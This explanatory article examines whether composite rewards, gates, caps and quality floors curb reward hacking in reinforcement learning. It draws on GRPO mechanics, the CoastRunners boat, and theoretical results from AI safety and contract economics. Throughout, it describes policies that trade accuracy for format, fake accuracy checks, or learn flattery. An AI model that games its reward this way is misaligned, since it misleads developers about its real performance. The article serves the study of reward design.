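# Do composite rewards and quality floors reduce reward hacking?

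## What reward hacking is, and how composite rewards and floors are built

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an AI system's reward but fails to serve, or harms, the goal the reward stands for. It arises in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system produces outputs, receives a numerical score (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, and training optimises the proxy rather than the goal itself. For example, a developer who wants sound mathematical reasoning can check whether the final number matches an answer key, and one who wants helpful conversation can train a second model to predict which reply people would prefer.

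Developers commonly respond by combining several measures in the reward, so that an output that scores well on one and badly on the others earns less. They may also set a quality floor, a minimum score on one measure below which an output earns nothing for another. Both methods need a formula to combine the scores, and the formulas differ a good deal in what they reward.

### From scores to changes in the model

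Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for producing outputs. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual setup, in which the policy receives a prompt and writes its output one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The policy typically receives a single score for the whole output, and only once the output is complete. That score may come from a reward model trained on human or AI preferences, from a fixed rule such as an answer key or a set of software tests, or from another language model acting as judge.

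Two algorithms dominate current practice in that survey, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is the easier to follow, and the language-model rewards quoted below all come from GRPO training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each question the policy writes a group of outputs, 64 in that paper, and the reward function scores every one. The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

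Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The result, Aᵢ, is the output's advantage. Training makes every token of that output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping limits the size of a single update, and a penalty limits how far the model drifts from an earlier reference copy.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an output's advantage depends entirely on how its score compares with those of other outputs for the same prompt. If all the outputs for a prompt earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, whether the outputs were all excellent or all terrible. Similarly, when a reward is a sum of terms, a term on which all the outputs score the same does not affect the comparison. A reward therefore shapes the policy only through how it ranks the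 outputs the policy already produces and how far apart it scores them.

### The boat that did not finish

The standard example of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play it. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

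Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The boat example fits this definition and was harmless. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, concede that most published cases are also harmless and note that designers can typically repair the objective once they have seen the failure, but they argue that the same mechanism becomes catastrophic in sufficiently capable systems.

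DeepMind (2020) interprets the boat race's points for targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps meant to make a task easier to learn, and says they changed the best available strategy from racing to circling. The designer could make the reward composite by adding a bonus for crossing the finish line, but this works only if the bonus is worth more than the points the boat gives up by leaving the lagoon. Alternatively, the designer could set a floor by counting the targets only for boats that finish. Circling endlessly would then earn nothing, although a boat that circled for most of the session and crossed the line at the end might still do very well.

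### The rules for combining terms

Suppose a reward function scores each output on n terms, r₁ to rₙ. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this list of scores the output's reward profile. Standard training needs one number per output, R, so some rule has to combine the scores into R.

Most developers use a weighted sum, which multiplies each term by a fixed weight and adds the results:

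R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its R1-Zero reasoning model on about the simplest composite reward possible, an accuracy score plus a format score with equal weights. The weights determine how far a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), a correct answer to a grade-school maths problem earns 2.0, while the five other terms (required tags, a number in the answer and so on) total 1.7, so they can never make up for a wrong answer. On the coding task in the same study, passing all the tests earns 1.0 and the other terms total 2.1. A program that passes must also parse, so it earns at least 1.5, but a well-presented program that fails can still score higher.

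Some developers change the reward weights on a schedule during training. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), a paper on models that call external software tools, lowers the maximum reward for format from 3 to 2 and raises the maximum for correctness from 2 to 3. The maximum for length stays at 1. Even with the final weights, a wholly incorrect call with perfect format and length (2 + 1) gets the same reward as a correct call that scores zero on both (3).

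A hard gate replaces the exchange rate with a condition. Write q for the score on the guarded measure, τ for the floor, and r for the reward behind the gate:

R = r if q ≥ τ, and R = 0 otherwise

If the guarded measure is either 0 or 1, multiplying by it also creates a hard gate, as in accuracy × (1 + format + length). *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, advises gating the reward on correctness once a model has hacked a reward with several objectives. The drawback of a hard gate is that all outputs below the floor get the same reward. With a floor of 0.7, outputs scoring 0.69 and 0.1 both earn zero, and if every output in a group is below the floor, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

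A soft gate opens gradually instead:

R = r × σ((q − τ)/T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The constant T sets how gradually the gate opens around the floor. With a floor of 0.7 and T at 0.05, an output that scores 0.6 on the guarded measure keeps 12 percent of its reward, one at 0.7 keeps half, and one at 0.8 keeps 88 percent. This gradual increase lets the policy learn to reach the floor. However, an output at 0.6 still beats one at 0.8 if its reward before gating, r, is more than about 7.4 times as large. That hardly matters if r has a narrow range, but if r is open-ended, a high enough value can outweigh the gate's reduction. Other curves also work, and Verma's chapter on gated rewards uses the SiLU or Swish function, z × σ(z).

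The minimum treats all terms alike and takes the worst:

R = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) gives a working instance. Its reward is the minimum of a format score, a length score and a diversity score, each 0 or 1, so that a reply earns 1 if it passes everything and 0 if it fails anything. With graded scores the minimum has an awkward property, since improving any term except the lowest changes nothing. A soft minimum smooths this out:

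R = −T × ln( (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)) / n )

As T shrinks, the soft minimum approaches the lowest score, and as T grows, it approaches the plain average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an average of 0.67, a minimum of 0.2 and, with T at 0.1, a soft minimum of 0.31. A small improvement in the lowest score raises the reward by almost the same amount, while an equal improvement in either of the other scores raises it by less than a thousandth as much.

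A cap works at the top of the scale:

R = min(r, c)

Raising the measure above the level c does not increase the reward. In a composite reward, a designer can cap each term before adding the terms together, which keeps one very large term from outweighing all the others.

The last rule, a constraint with a multiplier, places a floor on the average score and leaves individual outputs free to fall below it. The reward is a sum with a moving weight λ, and after each batch of outputs the training program adjusts that weight:

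R = r + λ(q − τ)

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η(τ − average q)

Here η is a small step size. While the average is below the floor, λ rises and the guarded measure counts for more; once the average clears the floor, λ falls. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a similar scheme in a system that suggests follow-up edits to images. After each batch, the training program computes the mean length reward and the share of suggestion sets that fall below a diversity floor, then raises or lowers the weights on length and diversity accordingly. Unlike a gate, a constraint of this kind applies to the average, so a policy that scores 1.0 on half its outputs and 0.4 on the other half satisfies a floor of 0.7. Also unlike a gate, the rule is a weighted sum at any given moment, and λ sets how much a gain in one measure offsets a loss in another.

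### One example under three rules

In this example, each output for a maths problem receives a score of 0 or 1 on accuracy, format and length, in that order. The table compares an equal-weight sum, a hard gate on accuracy, and the minimum.

| Output | Reward profile | Accuracy + format + length | Accuracy × (1 + format + length) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and tidy | [1,1,1] | 3 | 3 | 1 |
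| Right, well formatted, too long | [1,1,0] | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Right but untidy | [1,0,0] | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong but tidy | [0,1,1] | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, but fakes the accuracy check | [1,1,1] | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Under the sum, the wrong but tidy answer earns twice as much as the right but untidy one, and the same as a right answer that runs too long. Yuan and colleagues call this second effect profile aliasing. Different profiles add up to the same number, so the training algorithm cannot distinguish them.

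The effect on the policy follows from the GRPO formula. Suppose a group holds three wrong but tidy answers and one right but untidy answer. The sum gives scores of 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the advantages are +0.58 for each wrong answer and −1.73 for the right one, and training makes the only correct answer less likely. With the gate, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which reverses the signs of the advantages. With the minimum, all four answers score 0, so the group provides no training signal. The minimum therefore avoids rewarding tidiness over correctness, but it also discards the only evidence in the group that the policy can solve the problem. The problem with the sum also occurs in practice, as Yuan and colleagues observed wrong but tidy answers taking over a real training run.

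A heavier weight on accuracy would also fix the ranking. With three binary terms, any accuracy weight above 2 ranks every right answer above every wrong one, regardless of the other two terms. A multiplier can reach that weight automatically if average accuracy stays below its floor for long enough. In a group of wrong answers, however, the sum still favours the tidy ones, while the gate gives them all the same reward. Early in training, when nearly every answer is wrong, favouring tidy answers could help the policy learn the format that the answer checker needs, or it could teach the policy to produce the format without learning to answer correctly.

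### Trading and faking

The bottom row of the table shows a different problem, a wrong answer that the accuracy check accepts. Its profile is the same as a perfect answer's, so every rule gives it full marks. The soft gate opens, the soft minimum has no low term, and the cap doesn't apply. A multiplier does worse, because as faked answers raise the measured average above the floor, λ falls and accuracy counts for less in the reward.

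Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether a combining rule stops the policy from trading one measure for another, such as giving up accuracy for format, while every score is valid. The second is whether the rule stops the policy from faking a measure, which means raising the score without the thing the score is supposed to indicate. Yuan and colleagues explicitly classify the failure they studied as trading, since it requires no term to be invalid. The CoastRunners boat is also an example of trading if finishing counts as a measure, because it did hit its targets but gave up the race to do so. Concern about faking explains a design choice in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its developers used answer keys, compilers and test cases for the reasoning tasks instead of learned reward models, which they had found susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

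The choice of combining rule can do a lot to prevent trading, as the table shows, but it can't prevent faking by itself. A combining rule is a function of the reward profile, so under any rule, an output with faked scores earns the same reward as a genuine one with the same profile.

Adding another measure that the fake fails can help. If the example had a second, independent accuracy check and the fake fooled only one of the two, its four scores would be 1, 0, 1 and 1. An equal-weight sum would still give it 3, ahead of an honest but untidy answer at 2. A gate that requires both checks would give the fake 0 and the untidy answer 1. The combining rule therefore matters against faking only after some measure has caught the fake.

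Floors can also increase the incentive to fool a check. In the table, a model that learns to get a wrong but tidy answer past the accuracy check raises its reward from 2 to 3 under the sum and from 0 to 3 under the gate. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which reduces that difference and removes it completely when the group has only two distinct scores. Still, a gate makes the whole reward depend on one check, so that check needs to be reliable.

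### The 2016 proposals

The idea of using such rewards against reward hacking goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper illustrates the problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that fakes its results. If the robot were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes or cover the mess with something opaque. If its designer measured its work by how much bleach it used, it might pour bleach down the drain.

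"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists "multiple rewards" among ten possible remedies for reward hacking, because a combination "may be more difficult to hack and more robust". A designer could measure one reward formula with several separate physical devices, or use several proxies that each stand in for one loosely defined goal. The paper suggests combining the rewards by averaging, taking the minimum, taking quantiles "or something else entirely", but cautions that some bad behaviours may affect all the reward functions in a correlated manner. In the example above, a wrong answer that fools both accuracy checks would do this. Similarly, a cleaning robot could fool two cameras as well as one by throwing a sheet over the mess.

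"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists "reward capping" separately. It suggests that a simple maximum might be effective in some cases because it removes the attraction of extreme strategies with a low probability and a very high payoff. It adds that a cap cannot prevent the robot from closing its eyes, and that designers might need to cap total reward rather than reward per timestep. The boat race supports the second point. Each target in the lagoon was worth ordinary points, so a cap on reward per timestep would have changed nothing. A cap on the total, set at what a good race earns, would have removed the advantage of circling but left the agent no reason to prefer the race.

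The list does not include a quality floor in the sense used here, where one measure earns reward only after another has passed a threshold. The closest idea is taking the minimum of several rewards. Amodei and colleagues presented all ten ideas as preliminary. They said that work on the problem had so far been mostly theoretical, and they asked for experiments that would induce reward hacking and test solutions to it.

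## Mathematical results on adding more terms to a reward

Amodei and colleagues did not prove in 2016 that several rewards are harder to hack than one. Theorists have since studied the question with models in which a designer cares about many things but rewards only some of them. Several of these models borrow from economics, where an employer writing a pay contract faces much the same problem.

### A goal with more attributes than the reward

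*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world with L attributes, and a human's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint function C also rises with every attribute, and a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute therefore means lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The human gives a robot a proxy for U that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

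They prove in Theorem 1 that if the world settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed share of the common resource to increase an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the supposed final state would not have been the best one.

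The theorem covers any continuous proxy that strictly increases with each of its attributes, including the weighted sum and the soft minimum. The same argument works for the plain minimum, since the robot can raise the lowest attribute by spreading the freed resource over all the attributes in the proxy. The argument fails for a cap, because above the cap more of the resource doesn't increase the proxy.

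If the designer adds one more attribute to the proxy, the robot loses reward whenever it lowers that attribute, so the attribute has some protection. By the same theorem, the L − J − 1 attributes that the proxy still omits all end at their minimums. How well the new attribute is protected depends on its weight. If the constraint is linear and the proxy is a weighted sum, the robot puts everything into whichever attribute earns the most reward per unit of resource and runs down the other attributes in the proxy too.

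The benefit of adding a term to a reward depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. They optimised every possible pair of attributes, and each time total utility rose at first but later fell below its starting level.

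If no attribute in this example can go below zero, a robot that maximises the sum of J attributes ends up setting each of them to 10/√J and the rest to zero, so total utility is 10√J. A harsher variant shows the effect of allowing attributes to fall far below zero. The four attributes can add up to at most zero, each can fall as low as −6, and utility is −(e^(−s₁) + … + e^(−s₄)), so shortages lower utility far more than surpluses raise it. The robot maximises the same expression, but with only the rewarded attributes included. All four attributes start at zero, where utility is −4.

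| Attributes in the reward | Final utility, recommender | Final utility, harsher variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −1,210 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −807 |
| 3 | 17.3 | −404 |
| 4 | 20.0 | −4 |

Each added term improves the result in both columns. In the recommender, a reward with three of the four terms achieves 87 percent of the best possible utility. In the harsher variant, a reward with three of the four terms leaves the human with a utility of −404, whereas switching the robot off at the start would have kept it at −4.

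Theorem 2 generalises the second column. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, some missing attribute can fall far enough. Second, for every utility level, the set of possible states with at least that utility is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, the second condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some technical conditions, guarantee this.

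The paper also has a more hopeful result, that rewarding two attributes at a time can be enough if the human keeps choosing the right two. Suppose the robot can hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, and the human regularly replaces the proxy with one that rewards the two attributes currently yielding the most and the least utility per unit of resource. Given some smoothness and curvature assumptions, this process converges on the best state for the human. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding the other attributes constant is the hard part, since the human may not know what they all are.

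### Proxies that are safe for every policy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on competition for a shared resource. Skalse and colleagues drop that assumption and look for proxies that are safe under any optimisation at all. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. With V₁ and V₂ for the expected total of each reward, this means

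V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy that gains on the proxy can never lose on the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes the pair unhackable, even though the kitchen still earns nothing. This one extra term is enough only because the kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room. If the kitchen were worth 1.5, the robot could clean the attic instead of the kitchen and leave the owner worse off.

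A reward with all the right terms can still be hackable if the weights are wrong. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy assigns 1 to each. The proxy then ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3). If the kitchen were worth 2 instead, the same proxy would be unhackable.

These examples assume that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can act at random, the good case no longer holds. Take the proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom, and suppose each of the three rooms adds 1 to the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, 60 percent of the time, the proxy rises to 0.6 and the true reward falls to 0.6.

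Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general in finite environments where rewards depend only on the current state and action. Two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies if no switch between policies in the set raises one expected reward and lowers the other. If the set includes an open set (roughly, some policy together with all its slight variations), this holds only if the two rewards rank every policy in the set identically or one of them is constant across it. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. When two linear functions increase in even slightly different directions, some change raises one and lowers the other, and any open set of policies contains a pair that differ by such a change.

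Language models choose words at random from learned probabilities, and training adjusts those probabilities in small steps, so the theorem's condition fits them fairly well. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not avoid the theorem, because that set also contains an open set. For any finite set of policies with some variety in behaviour, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, but it is of little use to a designer who does not know the true reward well enough to find it.

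The theorem rules out a complete guarantee against hacking for composite rewards. A weighted sum is also a reward function, and so is a gate or a minimum if one treats the whole output as a single action. All of them are hackable over randomised policies unless they rank those policies exactly as the goal does. However, a proxy counts as hackable even if it errs on only one obscure pair of policies, so extra terms may make hacking much rarer without making the proxy unhackable. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict, "arguably too strict".

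Faking also limits what a reward can achieve. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) uses a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which the designer can reward only coarse features of an output, each affected by several of its underlying qualities. In this model, some outputs cannot be obtained with any reward that rises with the features. For example, if a unit of genuine work raises a test score by 1 and a readability score by 1, while a unit of faking raises them by 2 and 1.5, faking gets a higher reward than genuine work under any such reward.

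### Paying for the task that can be measured

Adding a term always helped in the harsher variant of the four-attribute example, but an older model from economics shows how it can do harm. Economists had long treated pay as a compromise between motivating workers and sparing them risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this theory left it puzzling that employment contracts so often specify fixed wages. Their paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) offers an explanation that applies even where good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives: most jobs contain several tasks, and pay affects how workers divide their effort among them.

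In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost that depends on all the efforts together. The employer sees a noisy measure of each task, and some of the measures are too noisy to be useful. Pay is a fixed wage plus each measure multiplied by its own rate. The worker raises effort on a task until the cost of a little more effort equals the extra pay it would bring.

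A small example shows what follows. A teacher divides effort between test preparation, t₁, and creative problem-solving, t₂. The school can measure only test preparation, and pays a bonus α per unit of it. The teacher enjoys the work up to a point, and effort on either task makes the other more tiring. Let the teacher's cost be

½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 1.5(t₁ + t₂)

The teacher sets the marginal cost of test preparation equal to α and the marginal cost of creative work equal to zero. Solving the two equations gives t₁ = 1 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 1 − 2α/3. Suppose also that pupils need both kinds of teaching, so the value of the teaching is t₁ × t₂.

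| Bonus | Test preparation | Creative work | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, but a bonus twice as large brings no benefit. The largest bonus triples test preparation and leaves the teaching worthless. The harm comes from the term ½t₁t₂ in the cost. Without that term, a bonus for test preparation would not affect creative work. If the term were negative, the bonus would increase both.

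For this reason, Holmstrom's Nobel lecture recommends weaker incentives when some tasks are easier to measure than others, according to MIT Sloan. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes another remedy, splitting the job so that one teacher earns bonuses for mathematics scores and another earns a salary for the rest of the work. Economists have since tested the model's predictions on paid workers.

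Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model differs in what the agent does without a reward. Their robot has no reason of its own to preserve an attribute that the reward omits. All the omitted attributes are at their minimums by the end of optimisation, so adding another term cannot push them lower. The teacher is initially willing to do some unmeasured work, which a new bonus can displace.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the multitask model to reward design. Fetching coffee is at least two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, though a designer may think of it as one. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for a fast journey without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that the designer may need to reward speed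 less than seems ideal, so that weak and unreliable rewards for cooperation still have an effect. In some cases the designer should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also make a case for adding terms, using another part of contract theory. When an employer cannot specify a job fully, one solution is to sell the business to the worker, who then cares about everything that affects profit. The equivalent for a photo-tagging system might be to reward it for the size of the social network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity, as well as for accurate tags. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, and they suggest the error probably damaged all of these broader measures. The two recommendations are compatible because a term for the overall result brings neglected qualities into the reward, whereas a term for one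 easily measured part can draw effort away from them.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, rebuild the multitask model for AI and reach a stronger conclusion, that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and developers cannot correct it like a bug. Their main result has four axioms. Quality has N dimensions, evaluation covers only K of them, the agent's behaviour responds to evaluation, and the agent has a limited budget of effort. The agent divides its effort to maximise a weighted total of the qualities, with these weights:

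covered by evaluation: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

not covered: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the value of quality i to the designer and rᵢ is its weight in the reward. The agent has partly absorbed the designer's goal, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the reward, rather than that goal, drives its behaviour.

Proposition 1 follows from comparing these weights with the designer's. The uncovered qualities have the lowest ratio of agent's weight to true weight. With diminishing returns and a fixed budget, each therefore gets less effort than the designer would choose, and total value falls short of the maximum. Wang and Huang credit this result to Holmstrom and Milgrom. They add a distortion index, which is the same ratio of weights, and which a developer could compute from a reward model before deployment. For instance, if human raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but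 pleasing one, the reward overweights satisfaction, and Wang and Huang predict flattery.

A covered quality with an index above 1 can get too little effort, contrary to Corollary 1, under which it would get too much. For example, take three equally valuable qualities whose output is the square root of effort, with λ at 0.5 and reward weights of 1.2, 9 and 0. The first has an index of 1.1 but gets under 5 percent of the effort, when the ideal is a third, because the large reward on the second draws effort away from the other two. A developer therefore has to compare the indices with one another, and adding a heavily weighted term changes what the others imply.

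The number of terms also matters in this model. Suppose ten qualities are equally valuable, again with square-root returns and λ = 0.5, and the reward puts a weight of 3 on each quality it covers.

| Qualities covered, out of 10 | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 9 | 97% |
| 10 | 100% |

With no evaluation, all the weights are in the right proportion, so the agent's choices are undistorted. The first two terms add distortion, and later terms gradually reduce it. This undermines part of Wang and Huang's Proposition 2, which concerns agents with many software tools. They assume that tools interact in pairs, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. They correctly deduce that coverage shrinks towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of qualities. They then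 conclude that distortion must exceed that of any system with fixed coverage, citing Proposition 1 for the claim that distortion rises as coverage falls. But Proposition 1 shows only that some loss exists. In the example above, covering 2 of 1,000 qualities would leave the agent at 99 percent of the best possible value.

However, as λ approaches 1 and the reward becomes the only influence on behaviour, the share of value achieved in this example approaches √(K/N), so every added term helps. The same happens in the recommender example, where J attributes out of four gave a share of √(J/4). Whether a few extra terms help or hurt therefore depends heavily on what else shapes the policy.

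Wang and Huang argue that a reward model that judges an agent's whole performance with a single score still evaluates only one dimension, however sophisticated the model is. But their own formula for the designer's objective, the weighted total of all N qualities, also produces a single number, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. The damage comes from qualities that don't affect the score, or affect it by the wrong amount, rather than from the score being a single number. Otherwise every composite reward would be equally poor, since they all produce one number.

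### Whether a trained model allocates effort

Wang and Huang's argument requires only that a language model behave as if it were maximising an objective of the form they describe. They do not claim that it has preferences or feels effort. They propose checking this assumption with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a test from consumer economics. An experimenter would vary the model's token budget and the number of tokens that different kinds of work require, then see whether the model's choices are consistent with any single objective. They report no experiments.

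The assumption is reasonable for some qualities. A coding agent with a limit on its output has to divide its tokens between writing tests, checking edge cases and documenting the code. The assumption fits other qualities badly. A flattering answer can take as many tokens as an honest one, and a model gives it because raters prefer it, not to save effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint handles flattery better because it requires only that two attributes conflict, for whatever reason.

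Some qualities also improve together. More careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, in which case rewarding accuracy would also raise coherence. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the distortion, but argue that it persists as long as some quality the reward leaves out is imperfectly linked to those it covers. How much the distortion matters would vary by task and can only be determined by measurement.

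The part of behaviour that the reward does not drive is harder to interpret. A teacher has tastes and professional standards, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system gets its goal from its designer, and that conflict arises only when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. The nearest equivalent to a teacher's standards is probably the habits a model brings from earlier training, which a penalty on drift from a reference copy helps to preserve. Wang and Huang assume that this part of behaviour matches the designer's values exactly. But a model's earlier habits may include many that its designer dislikes, and then even the zero-evaluation case would fall short of 100 percent.

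### From the optimum to a training run

These models describe what an agent would do after perfect optimisation, or what some sequence of policies could do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot eventually maximises the proxy, and the economic models solve for the agent's best response. If a reward leaves out a valued attribute, a perfect optimiser has an incentive to sacrifice that attribute whenever doing so frees resources, and no choice of weights on the other terms removes that incentive.

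Actual training proceeds in small steps, using outputs that the policy happens to produce, and stops when the developer decides. A run on the recommender example could end early, while true utility was still rising. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on policies far from optimal, and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also warn that better optimisation can bring sudden changes in behaviour. In some experiments, the proxy and the true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses while the proxy still rises.

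Marklund and colleagues treat the strength of optimisation as a variable. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe for a highly capable agent to optimise. They suggest that for a coding agent this could mean specifying millions or billions of outcomes at perhaps a terabyte each, which is far more information than any practical list of terms could contain. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or nothing outside a known group of similar ones, so the bound may be too high for reward models that generalise well.

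Their second result is more encouraging. They add a penalty for moving away from a safe starting policy, much like the drift penalty in language-model training. Under a mild condition on the starting policies, they prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: for any positive limit on information, however small, optimising some proxy within the limit, at some strength, does better than the starting policy. As with the teacher's small bonus, optimising a poor measure moderately can be worthwhile even when optimising it strongly would be ruinous. But the theorem shows only that a suitable strength exists, and a developer would still need some independent check on the goal to find it.

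The theorems don't predict how often reward hacking occurs, so this has to be measured by experiment. Skalse and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who hand-built proxy rewards for a range of environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

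## Mathematical results on floors, gates and caps

Neither a floor nor a weighted sum can make a proxy safe under every kind of optimisation, but a floor can achieve trade-offs between two measures that no choice of weights can.

### Splitting one unit of effort

Suppose an agent splits one unit of effort between speed, s, and quality, q, so that s + q = 1. Its designer wants decent work done reasonably fast, at about s = 0.4 and q = 0.6. If the reward is the weighted sum s + wq, substituting s = 1 − q gives

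R = 1 + (w − 1)q

The agent puts all its effort into speed when w is below 1, because the reward then falls as quality rises, and all of it into quality when w is above 1. When w is exactly 1, every split earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to pick the one the designer wants. If the designer instead rewards speed only when quality is at least 0.6, the agent puts 0.6 of its effort into quality, because it earns nothing otherwise, and the remaining 0.4 into speed.

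The floor is also more robust to change. If a new tool doubles the speed that each unit of effort produces, the agent with the floor keeps quality at 0.6 and doubles its speed to 0.8. An agent rewarded by a weighted sum with w = 1.5 switches from producing only quality to producing only speed, because a unit of effort now earns 2 on speed and only 1.5 on quality.

The weighted sum fails in this example because the trade-off is a straight line, but it can succeed when returns diminish. If each score is the square root of the effort behind it, a weight of about 1.22 on quality leads the agent to spend 60% of its effort on quality.

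A graph of all the achievable pairs of scores shows the general rule. Pairs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means sliding that line outwards as far as it can go while still touching the achievable region. If the region's edge bulges outwards, each point on it can be reached with some choice of weights, but no choice reaches the points inside a dent, because the line last touches the region at points on either side.

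Some points inside a dent can still be on the Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs. A policy is on the front if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). All three are on the front if the agent must always repeat the same action. But with weights that add up to 1, the (1, 1) action earns 1 and the better of the other two earns at least 1.5, so no weights select (1, 1). *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) reports that rules for turning several scores into one often approximate the front poorly.

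This objection to weighted sums is weaker if the agent can randomize. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the first two actions averages (1.5, 1.5), which beats (1, 1) on both objectives. Roijers and colleagues show that mixtures of the policies that weighted sums can find always match or beat the rest of the front. However, the weighted sum doesn't determine which mixture the agent chooses. In the effort example, every mixture earns the same reward at w = 1.

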